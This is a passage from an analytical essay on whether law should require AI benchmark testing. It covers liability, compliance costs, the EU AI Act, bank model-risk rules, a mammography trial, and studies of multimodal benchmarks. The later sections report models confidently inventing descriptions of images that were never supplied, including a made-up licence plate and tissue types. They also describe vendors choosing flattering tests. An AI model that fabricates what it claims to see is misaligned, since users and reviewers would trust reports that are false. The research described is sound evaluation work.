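A California bill, SB 813, would have let private organisations certify AI developers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, certification would have given a developer an affirmative defence in suits over injury or property damage, except where the harm came from intentional misconduct. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that the bill stalled and that its backers planned a revised version for 2026, with changes to the legal protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which favours outside audits of leading AI companies, warns that a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits "would make things worse" for almost everyone involved.

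Legislators can avoid most of this by stating that a passing score is a minimum and no defence in court. The idea would be familiar to American judges. Fryc cites cases in which following industry standards did not protect companies from punitive damages, for example because they knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn people.

Jin and colleagues' findings also lend some support to a benchmark. The researchers blame the gaps largely on vague drafting, since ASB 018 often requires laboratories only to "address" or "consider" a matter, and they recommend that standards spell out minimum activities. A benchmark with fixed items and a fixed scoring rule leaves much less room for a token effort. But they also found that laboratories mostly tested the software, although the standard's drafters wanted them to test the analysts and the software together. A benchmark that covers only the model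 would likewise leave out the people who use it.

### What testing costs small firms

A fixed testing cost takes a larger share of revenue from small companies than from large ones. If a required test costs $200,000, a vendor with $2 million in annual sales spends 10% of its revenue on it, while a vendor with $2 billion spends 0.01%. The cost could push small vendors out of the market and leave buyers with less choice.

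The price of running a benchmark varies widely with the kind of test. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects figures for existing benchmarks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents on work such as coding and customer service, spent about $40,000 to run 9 models on 9 benchmarks. This averages roughly $500 per model per benchmark, although a single run on one benchmark can cost $2,829. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a careful tester repeats the tasks. Running every task eight times would raise the total to about $320,000.

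FCMBench and other tests in which a model answers fixed questions are much cheaper. On one large set of language benchmarks, researchers cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still got nearly the same ranking of models. For agents, the best comparable saving is a factor of 2 to 3.5. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score also falls between 9-fold and 900-fold each year.

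A shortened test works better for ranking products than for deciding whether they pass. Researchers cut one 14,000-question benchmark to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. A buyer comparing scores of 60 and 80 can ignore that error, but it could lift a product with a true score of 69 over a pass mark of 70. The strictest mandate, which sets a pass mark, would therefore need the longer, more expensive test.

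Companies have to pay to document their results and prove that they comply, as well as to run the test. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) puts the maximum cost of the AI Act's high-risk rules for all providers together at €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. Documentation and the provision of information cost about €8,000 per system. The yearly totals cover all of providers' duties under the high-risk rules, including risk management and human oversight, so a benchmark alone would cost less.

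The same document gives a reason to favour common standards. Its estimates assume that companies can follow harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that create a presumption of compliance. Without them, the Commission expects costs to rise by about 34%, or €68 million to €204 million a year, because each company must work out for itself what the law requires. The 34% is a rough figure from a survey in which about 40% of respondents gave no estimate, and the arithmetic works only if they expected no increase. Still, a small firm may find it cheaper to take a test designed by someone else than to design one and defend it to a regulator.

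Trade groups report much larger losses. The App Association's *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, based on a survey of more than 1,000 small firms in Europe and the United States, puts the average cost of regulatory delays at $109,000 to $375,000 a year for each small European or British technology firm. However, the association represents app developers and campaigns against such rules, and the survey concerns technology regulation in general. Jones (2025) reports in *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* that 44% of small US firms also blamed regulation for delays in product development, compared with nearly 60% of European ones. The United States had no comparable AI law, so many of the delays must have other causes.

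Legislators can reduce the burden on small companies without dropping the requirement. In *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), the App Association welcomes the changes to the AI Act that took effect in August 2026. Companies with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover can now file simplified technical documents and scale their quality management to their size. They also get priority access to sandboxes, where they can try out products under a regulator's supervision. A mandate could go further and have the public pay for the test itself, so that a small vendor's only significant expense would be the engineer's time to submit the model.

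### Governments and companies that oppose binding rules

The US government leads the political opposition. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September the United States hosted ministers from the G20 group of large economies and asked them to avoid new AI rules. David Sacks, an outside adviser to President Trump, told them that "a thicket of laws" already applies. But Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reports that officials within the administration were still debating whether to create an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves.

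The heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and Tesla took the same side at the meeting, warning that aggressive regulation could limit AI's benefits, according to OODA Loop's *Tech CEOs, Trump Administration Ask G-20 to Adopt Pro-AI Policies*. They have money at stake, because government requirements could cut the industry's profits by slowing releases or forcing changes to products, as Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) notes.

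The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that G20 ministers unanimously adopted a non-binding text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). The text asks governments to apply their existing rules for each sector and to write new ones only for gaps. It favours voluntary, industry-led standards and asks regulators to count the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption".

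The loss from delaying a model can be substantial. If a required test had delayed TD's mortgage agent by six months, the bank's staff would have spent up to 15 more hours on each application during that time, and borrowers would have waited longer for an answer. But a regulator also has to count the wrong decisions that the test would have prevented, and the principles include no method for comparing the two.

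The G20 text doesn't mention benchmarks, and parts of it support the case for testing. It endorses "performance-based and outcome-oriented standards", which set a result and let companies reach it by any technical means. If a banking regulator used its existing powers to require that mortgage software catch a certain share of forgeries, it would be following much of the G20's advice. An order that every vendor take one named test would be harder to reconcile with that advice.

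## The case for requiring evaluation without naming the test

The two lenders in the forgery example needed different software because a missed forgery cost one of them more than thirty times as much as it cost the other. A law could accommodate both by requiring each lender, or its supplier, to show that the software works for that lender's purpose. The companies would choose the test and a regulator would check the evidence. People who take this middle position agree with opponents of benchmarks that one pass mark can't suit every user, and with supporters that a vendor's brochure isn't enough evidence.

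The EU AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems to evaluate them but does not name the test. Bank supervisors have taken the same approach to banks that use models since long before generative AI existed.

### What Article 15 requires

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the accuracy rule for "high-risk" systems, which carry the Act's most detailed duties. A provider, meaning a company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, must design the system to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout its life. What is appropriate depends on the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", according to Recital 74, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it. A pay stub reader that gets 1 figure in 20 wrong might therefore be acceptable today and unacceptable once most of its rivals get 1 in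 100 wrong.

The provider decides the system's intended purpose. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the definition of intended purpose includes the conditions of use given in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A company that advertises its software for phone photos of pay stubs therefore has to reach an appropriate accuracy on those photos.

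Article 15 mentions benchmarks only in its second paragraph, which requires the European Commission to work with specialist measurement bodies to "encourage, as appropriate," the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers don't have to run any particular benchmark. Recital 74 mentions EU law on weighing instruments, which sets maximum errors. But an inspector can check any shop's scales with a known weight, and nobody has an equivalent reference for checking a model's work on mortgage files.

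The third paragraph requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The provider chooses those metrics, so the supplier of the street camera detector that raises about 100 false alarms a day could declare it "99% accurate". A regulator could object that the Act requires the "relevant" metrics, and that plain accuracy is not relevant to rare events.

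Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before selling it, using metrics and thresholds set in advance and suited to the intended purpose. Article 10 requires test data that represent the place and setting in which the system will be used. A company that developed its software on German pay slips must therefore test it on Portuguese pay slips before selling it to Portuguese banks.

After the sale, the provider must keep collecting data on how the system performs in use and correct any problems, which is known as post-market monitoring. The Commission was due to impose a single template for monitoring plans. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, removed that requirement so that providers could tailor their monitoring. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

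### Which loan and camera systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Several common uses of multimodal models in finance and monitoring are missing from the list or are borderline cases.

| Use | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Detecting financial fraud, such as forged applications | No, because of an express exception |
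| Reading documents for a human loan officer | Depends on the task |
| Checking a customer's selfie against an ID photo | No |
| Recognising people at a distance from a database of faces | Yes, where the law allows it at all |
| Setting priorities for sending out police or ambulances | Yes |
| Alerting staff to smoke or a collapsed person | Usually not |

Document readers are the hardest systems to classify. The Act exempts a system that would otherwise be high-risk if it only does a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for a human assessment, unless it profiles people, which includes automatically evaluating their economic situation. Software that copies an income figure from a pay stub into a form is probably exempt. An agent like TD's, which looks for inconsistencies and writes a summary of the borrower's file, is harder to exempt, and a European bank's lawyers could argue for or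 against it. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons, and the authorities can ask to see them.

The smoke and collapse detector in Seoul's Gangdong district does not identify people, so Europe's face recognition rules would not apply to it. It could still be high-risk if a city used it as a safety component in managing road traffic, or to decide which emergency gets the first ambulance. If it only alerts staff who then look at the footage, it is probably not on the list of high-risk uses, and its supplier would have no duty under Article 15 to show that it works.

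These gaps come from the list of uses, and a law that named a benchmark could just as easily have them. Legislators who want evidence about fall detectors would have to add them to the list either way.

### Harmonised standards and the delay

A small vendor that has to reach an "appropriate" accuracy may reasonably want to know how, and harmonised standards are meant to explain this. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to write a standard. A committee of experts drafts it, and the national members comment and vote on the draft in a stage called the enquiry. They normally hold a second, formal vote on the final text. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and any provider that follows the standard is then legally presumed to meet the matching parts of the Act.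 A provider may ignore the standard, but it must then prove compliance another way.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission has requested standards, including accuracy, robustness, human oversight and the quality of datasets. The work is late, so to speed it up, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that their members could skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leave any comments for the standard's next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary.

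In October 2026 the Commission announced the first reference to a harmonised standard for high-risk AI, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, or how a company organises its work, but does not specify how accurate a product should be.

The standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is still a draft. The *AI trustworthiness framework* record from DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of the project to September 2025 and the draft's German edition to January 2027. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a separate Part 4 on accuracy alone, so the drafters may have split the subject in two. Both records describe a standard for every sector. A standard that broad can explain how to choose and report a metric, but it could hardly specify how many pay stubs a document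 reader may misread. Providers will therefore probably still choose their own tests once it is finished.

A later standard for credit software could go further and name a dataset and a threshold. Following it would be optional, but many small vendors would probably find that easier than proving compliance another way, and would treat the named test as compulsory. In practice, there could then be little difference between requiring a benchmark and recommending one, and the membership of the drafting committee would matter a great deal. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards organisations do this work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

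The missing standards also delayed the law's high-risk duties, most of which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring and face recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council gave late standards as a main reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities.

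Products already on sale have longer to comply. If a vendor sells the first copy of a credit-scoring system in November 2027, it may keep selling that type of system without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. If regulators treat a new underlying model as a significant change, vendors that update often will lose this exemption quickly. The exemption would then give vendors a reason to keep old models in place, which conflicts with the law's concern with accuracy.

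### Bank supervision in the United States

American bank supervisors have more experience with this approach. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on "model risk", the danger that a bank loses money because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017.

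According to the consultancy Protiviti (2026), SR 11-7 described three parts of validation: conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. For a model that predicts whether borrowers will default, reviewers would first ask whether its design and data make sense, then compare its predictions with what happened. If the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 200 should have defaulted, and 400 would show that something was wrong. The bank would repeat the comparison as its customers and the economy changed.

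Reviewers were generally supposed to have had no part in building the model and no stake in its approval. A bank that bought a model from a vendor was supposed to validate it locally by checking it against the bank's own outcomes. The regulators named no dataset or pass mark, so each bank set its own limits and defended them to its examiners.

The agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the three parts of validation and still describes checking vendors' models as sound practice. It is weaker in other respects. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Their guidance on independence now puts the rigour of a review ahead of the reviewer's place in the organisation. A bank may use a model before validating it if the business need is urgent, although the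 agencies suggest closer monitoring or limits on its use in the meantime.

Examiners will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. SR 11-7 was never binding in the way a statute is either, but the new version makes this explicit.

The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". If a US bank used an agent like TD's, the guidance would not formally apply to the agent but would still cover the bank's old statistical credit model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

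American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left generative AI out because it changes too fast for any fixed framework, and that banks still have to govern it. If that is the reason, it is an even stronger argument against a fixed benchmark, which is much more specific than a page of principles. But the omission also means that the agencies' principles don't cover the systems that a requirement to evaluate, without a named test, is meant to cover.

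The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap in November with a framework for its examiners on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a failure could do. By that measure, a simple program that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework covers testing before use and monitoring afterwards. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that monitoring may address rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. A bank that uses software to read documents might track how often the software misreads a figure and how often it invents one.

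Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework creates no new expectations for banks and that they needn't use it to assess themselves. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have published their own list of questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

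Opinions differ on whether examiners can do much with these documents. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that they already have tools to check that banks' AI operates safely. But Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank formally. She has a point, because a duty that lets a bank choose its own test relies on someone being able to say that the bank chose badly.

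### British and Canadian rules

Countries are diverging on this question, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The British rules contain no exemption for generative AI. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published them in 2023 as *Model risk management principles for banks*, and they took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, in practice mostly larger ones.

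The authority's definition of a model includes methods whose output is qualitative, so it can cover software that reads a bank statement and writes a summary. Validators must be independent of the people who develop the model. A bank that buys a model must validate its own use of it, then compare the model's performance with the bank's own outcomes. The bank must also keep monitoring the model and revalidate it periodically, and a named senior manager is accountable for the whole process. Like regulators in the United States, the authority does not require a specific test.

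Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions regulates TD. The office's revised guideline on model risk, E-23, takes effect in May 2027 and expressly includes AI and machine learning.

The European and banking rules divide the work of testing sensibly. The AI Act requires the supplier to test the product before selling it, on data that resemble the intended setting. Model-risk rules require the bank to test it again on its own files, with its own prompts and staff. A town that buys a camera system has no equivalent of a bank examiner, so monitoring systems would usually not get the second test.

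### A trial with 106,000 women

Neither set of rules specifies how strong the evidence must be. A Swedish breast cancer screening trial produced close to the strongest evidence anyone has gathered for an AI system in use. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*.

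The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two kinds of screening. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in Sweden. In the other, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read the lower-risk images and two read the riskiest ones, aided by the system's marks on suspicious areas.

To find out what each method had missed, the researchers followed the women for two years and counted "interval" cancers, those diagnosed between screenings. Screening with AI found 338 cancers and missed 82, so its recall was 338 out of 420, or 80.5%. Screening without AI found 262 and missed 93, a recall of 73.8%. False alarms were no more common with AI.

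Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance that the trial should rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. Earlier results showed that AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The trial tested radiologists and software working together on the women who came for screening, whereas a benchmark of stored mammograms would have tested only the software. If the radiologists had trusted the software too much and stopped looking carefully, this would have shown up as more interval cancers.

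The system in this trial reads only breast images, so its success is not evidence that a general multimodal model can read mammograms, let alone bank statements. The trial was also too slow for general-purpose models, whose developers release new versions several times a year. Women joined in 2021 and 2022, and the final results came out in January 2026, so a vendor that had to run such a trial would get results for a product it no longer sold.

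Banks could run much smaller trials because mistakes in loan files are more common than breast cancer and are discovered sooner. Suppose staff misstate the borrower's income in 2% of files, and a bank hopes that software will cut this to 1%. If the bank randomly assigns files to staff alone or to staff with the software, it needs about 2,300 files in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A large mortgage lender could collect that many files in weeks.

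A cheaper option is to have the software read files that staff are already processing, without acting on its answers. A senior reviewer then checks the files where staff and software disagree, plus a random sample of the rest to look for errors that both made.

A town with one street incident a week could do neither in a reasonable time. It would have to stage incidents or pool its footage with other towns, and either would be the start of a common test.

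### Providers that choose flattering tests

The most serious objection to the middle position is that a provider free to choose its test will choose one that its product does well on. A vendor could test its pay stub reader on flat, clean scans and truthfully report that it reads 98% of income figures correctly. If the software manages only 80% on phone photos, and 40% of a bank's borrowers send phone photos, the bank will get about 9 wrong figures in every 100, when the instructions led it to expect 2.

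This is easier because the provider controls the intended purpose. It could state in the instructions that the software is only for flat scans, and the test would then match that purpose. A bank that read the instructions carefully would at least know that phone photos were untested.

Hospitals have already had this problem with a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the system on patient records from the University of Michigan's hospital. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the vendor had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. At the alert setting they examined, the system missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it by then. The case shows why nobody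 should rely on a vendor's figures alone. A test on local records exposed the problem, and requiring evaluation without naming the test would make such tests routine.

Defenders of the middle position reply first that the law can make cherry-picking visible. Under the AI Act, the provider's technical file must describe its test data and metrics and include dated, signed test reports. Authorities can demand the file and the test data. The provider must fix its metrics before testing, so it would break the law by running ten tests and keeping only the best one. However, the buyer receives only the instructions for use, and complete paperwork doesn't guarantee a thorough evaluation, as Jin and colleagues found with the crime laboratories' reports.

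Someone therefore has to review the file critically, and this is the weakest part of the European system. For most uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance. Biometric systems are currently the only listed use that may require assessment by an outside body. Apart from the Commission's separate powers over general-purpose models, the first outsider to examine a credit-scoring product may be an authority that opens the file after something has gone wrong. For systems that banks use, that authority will normally be the financial supervisor, which at least has experience challenging banks' models. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

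Lawsuits give providers another reason to test honestly. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products sold after 9 December 2026. If software injures someone, a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses. Someone who lay injured in the street because a detector missed the fall might be able to use these rules. A family that lost a house because software misread a pay stub would have to rely on other law, such as data protection or discrimination rules, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses. The bank is in a stronger position because it can write the declared accuracy into its contract and claim compensation if the product falls short.

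These replies work better for a large bank than for a small credit union, which has neither a validation team nor lawyers to negotiate its contracts. The credit union would still be unable to compare two vendors that had tested their products on different documents. A regulator could reduce that problem without naming a benchmark by requiring providers to report the number of each kind of mistake, the decision threshold, the source of the test documents and the share that were phone photos. The credit union could then see that one vendor's 98% came from clean scans and another's 93% came from photographs like those its own members send.

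## Whether multimodal benchmarks test what they claim to test

Multimodal benchmarks pair questions with images, so people treat a correct answer as evidence that the model understood the image. If the model could have worked out the answer from the wording of the question alone, the benchmark has poor construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure.

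### Six benchmarks without their images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford University, tested the assumption by removing the images from six popular benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks cover general subjects through images or video, and three are medical. The researchers ran four leading models of 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) on each benchmark with and without the images. The prompts were the same both times and did not mention that the images were missing.

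Without images, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60 to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical ones at the upper end. The researchers report that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Figures elsewhere in the same paper don't quite fit this claim. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro answered 32% of questions correctly without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points, which is more than its score without images. GPT-5.1's scores of 44% and 62% fit the claim better.

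The researchers wrote another 200 questions about images that didn't exist, and the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers call these descriptions mirages. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate, "BYR 3342", and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked what tissue was on a missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. When the researchers added a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the mirage rate rose to 90 to 100% for most models.

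This behavior also matters outside benchmarks, because a bank's software may report an income for a borrower whose pay stub failed to upload.

### A chest X-ray test passed without X-rays

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions with the images removed, then tested it on questions it had not seen. The model had 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. The small model outscored every frontier model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its written explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

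A model can answer questions correctly without learning anything about lungs if the questions contain patterns that it can learn from enough examples. For instance, "pneumonia" might be the right answer in most of the questions that offer it, or the software that helped write the questions might tend to make the right option longer than the others.

The small model had an advantage over the radiologists because it had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source. Its score is therefore weak evidence of medical ability, but it shows that a product that cannot see images could have met a legal requirement for a high score on ReXVQA. A vendor could get a similar result without deliberately cheating, because ordinary training on the public questions would teach a multimodal model the same patterns.

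### How to calculate a mirage score

Asadi and colleagues define the mirage score as a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. A model that gets 60% without images and 80% with them has a mirage score of 60/80, or 0.75.

Some of that 60% is luck, because random guessing gets 25% if every question has four options. Subtracting 25 from both numbers gives 35/55, or about 0.64. The correction is larger for yes-or-no questions, the only kind in the radiology test the researchers used. A model that scores 70% on such questions with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 0.71, even though it got nothing from the text. The reported average of 70 to 80% therefore overstates how much the models could infer from the text alone. For GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, which the researchers describe as having four options, the correction lowers the score from 0.63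 to 0.45.

The ratio also depends on how well a model uses images. *HumanVQA* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, scored 54.6% without images and 72.4% with them, a mirage score of 0.75. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 55.2% and 93.5%, which gives 0.59. The two models did about equally well without images, so the newer one has a lower mirage score only because it gets more from them. A buyer can't tell this from the ratio alone, so testers should publish both accuracies.

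A model's accuracy with and without the image can't show whether it used the image when it had one. For example, the answer to "Is the net pay on this stub lower than the gross pay?" is nearly always yes, so a model can get it right without looking. Another model might read both figures and catch the rare stub on which the answer is no. On a test of ordinary stubs, the two models would have the same scores. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that models never use images.

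Testers can distinguish a model that looks at the image from one that guesses by changing the image so that the expected answer is wrong. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) studied how GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon weigh what they expect against what a picture shows. In one of its experiments, each model followed its expectation over the picture on only 2 to 4 items. This suggests that current models usually look at the image, even when they could have guessed the answer.

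### Guessing and pretending

Benchmark developers often try to find questions that don't need the image by removing it and asking a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 this way and also without telling it that the image was missing. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they tried when the prompt said the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better in 23 of 30 subjects when it wasn't told, worse in 5 and the same in 2.

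The researchers suspect that a model works differently when it behaves as though an image were present, and picks up patterns it ignores when told to guess. They did not examine the model's internals, and the request to guess might just have made it more cautious. Either way, a benchmark builder who asks models to guess will miss some of the questions they can answer without the image.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked inside two smaller models whose internals are public. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model, without the image, answered that it couldn't see one. By rewording questions slightly, they found pairs of answers about the same image with opposite labels. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity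 as input, to tell the two kinds apart.

The simplest probes were right 57 to 81% of the time, depending on the model, the benchmark and the part of the network, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that saw only the words of the answers was right 45 to 67% of the time. Probes that compared the model's activity with and without the image did much better, reaching 97% on radiology questions, but their task may have been easier because the labels also came from comparing answers with and without the image.

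Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two causes. Sometimes the question's wording gives the answer away and the model ignores the image. At other times the model seems to form an internal picture of something that isn't there and answer from that. Removing clues from the wording would help only with the first cause. They present this explanation as a hypothesis, since their evidence is correlational and rests on rough labels. A regulator couldn't easily run such probes on a commercial model, because the vendor would have to give it access to the model's internals.

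### Removing the questions that models can guess

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) collected 11,500 college-level questions with images such as charts, maps and chemical structures, but some turned out not to need the image. One question asked which group gave the most support to the Grange, an American farmers' movement shown in a cartoon, and a text-only model correctly chose "Western farmers".

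Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the MMMU benchmark in *MMMU-Pro*. They had four text-only models attempt each question ten times and dropped any question that at least three of the models usually got right. They increased the number of options from four to ten to make guessing harder, and experts removed questions with no clear link to the image. The researchers also made a version in which the whole question appears inside a photo or screenshot, so a model has to read it from the image. GPT-4o scored 69.1% on the original benchmark, 54.0% with ten options and 49.7% when the question was inside the image.

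The fix was no longer working about a year later, when GPT-5.1 answered 48% of the MMMU-Pro questions without images in the Stanford study. Newer models have more background knowledge and infer more from a question's wording, so a filter based on 2024 models lets through questions that later models can guess.

Asadi and colleagues therefore propose B-Clean, which repeats the filtering with the very models under comparison:

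1. Each model takes the whole benchmark without images, and the tester records which questions it gets right.
2. The tester removes every question that at least one model got right.
3. As an option, the tester also trains a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training questions, then removes whatever that model can answer.
4. All the models take the remaining questions with images.

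The researchers tried it on three models and three benchmarks, without the optional step. It removed about three quarters of the questions.

| | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | MicroVQA (microscopy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before and after | 1,730 → 428 | 2,000 → 514 | 1,042 → 240 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% → 72.8% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 61.5% → 15.4% |
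| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% → 68.2% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 63.5% → 22.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro stayed in first place throughout, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. The new gaps between the two models are about 5 and 10 questions, so the swaps could easily be due to chance. The loss of GPT-5.1's eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro is more informative.

B-Clean is seriously flawed as a regulatory tool because it also removes questions that a model got right by luck. If three models guess at random on four-option questions, at least one will be right on 58% of the questions. With 28 models, as in the FCMBench comparison, lucky guesses alone would remove nearly every question. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, applied the rule to five models and found that it flagged 61% of multiple-choice questions, whereas pure guessing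 would have flagged 70%. The 61% figure is therefore almost no help in judging whether those questions needed their images.

The cleaned scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on the cleaned microscopy test is below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, probably because a model often gives the same answer with and without the image. The cleaning removes the questions on which that answer is right, leaving those on which it is wrong. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute or comparing them with scores of models not used in the cleaning. A legal pass mark would need an absolute score, and the set of questions would change whenever a vendor entered a new model.

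Repeated attempts would reduce the problem. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (October 2026), a benchmark of visual intuition, ran GPT-6 Astra three times on its 522 tasks without the images or videos. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 all three times. Removing only those 4 would leave 518 tasks.

### Reading a document and answering an exam

Ahmed and colleagues also compared accuracy with and without images on ten existing datasets, using five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows averages for six of the datasets. The figures are rough because a length limit cut off some answers and GPT-5.5 often returned nothing.

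| Dataset | Subject | Without images | With images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | Text in everyday photos | 9% | 84% | 0.11 |
| DocVQA | Scanned documents | 12% | 89% | 0.13 |
| InfographicVQA | Infographics | 34% | 88% | 0.39 |
| ReXVQA | Chest X-rays | 61% | 74% | 0.82 |
| MicroVQA | Microscopy | 57% | 60% | 0.95 |
| MedXpertQA | Expert medicine | 41% | 43% | 0.95 |

The problem is therefore worst for multiple-choice exams that draw on a lot of background knowledge, and fairly small for reading documents. A model can't infer an account number from the question "What is the account number?" In FCMBench, a test of loan software, most questions that ask for exact names, dates or amounts should be safe from guessing. But questions with only two possible answers, such as whether two documents belong to the same person, need closer checking.

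In NIST's public safety test, the model gets the same question about every set of video frames, so the wording gives no clue about which sets call for a yes and which for a no. The model could still use a visual shortcut, for example if the staged emergencies look different from the ordinary scenes in some irrelevant way, and testing the model without the images wouldn't reveal that.

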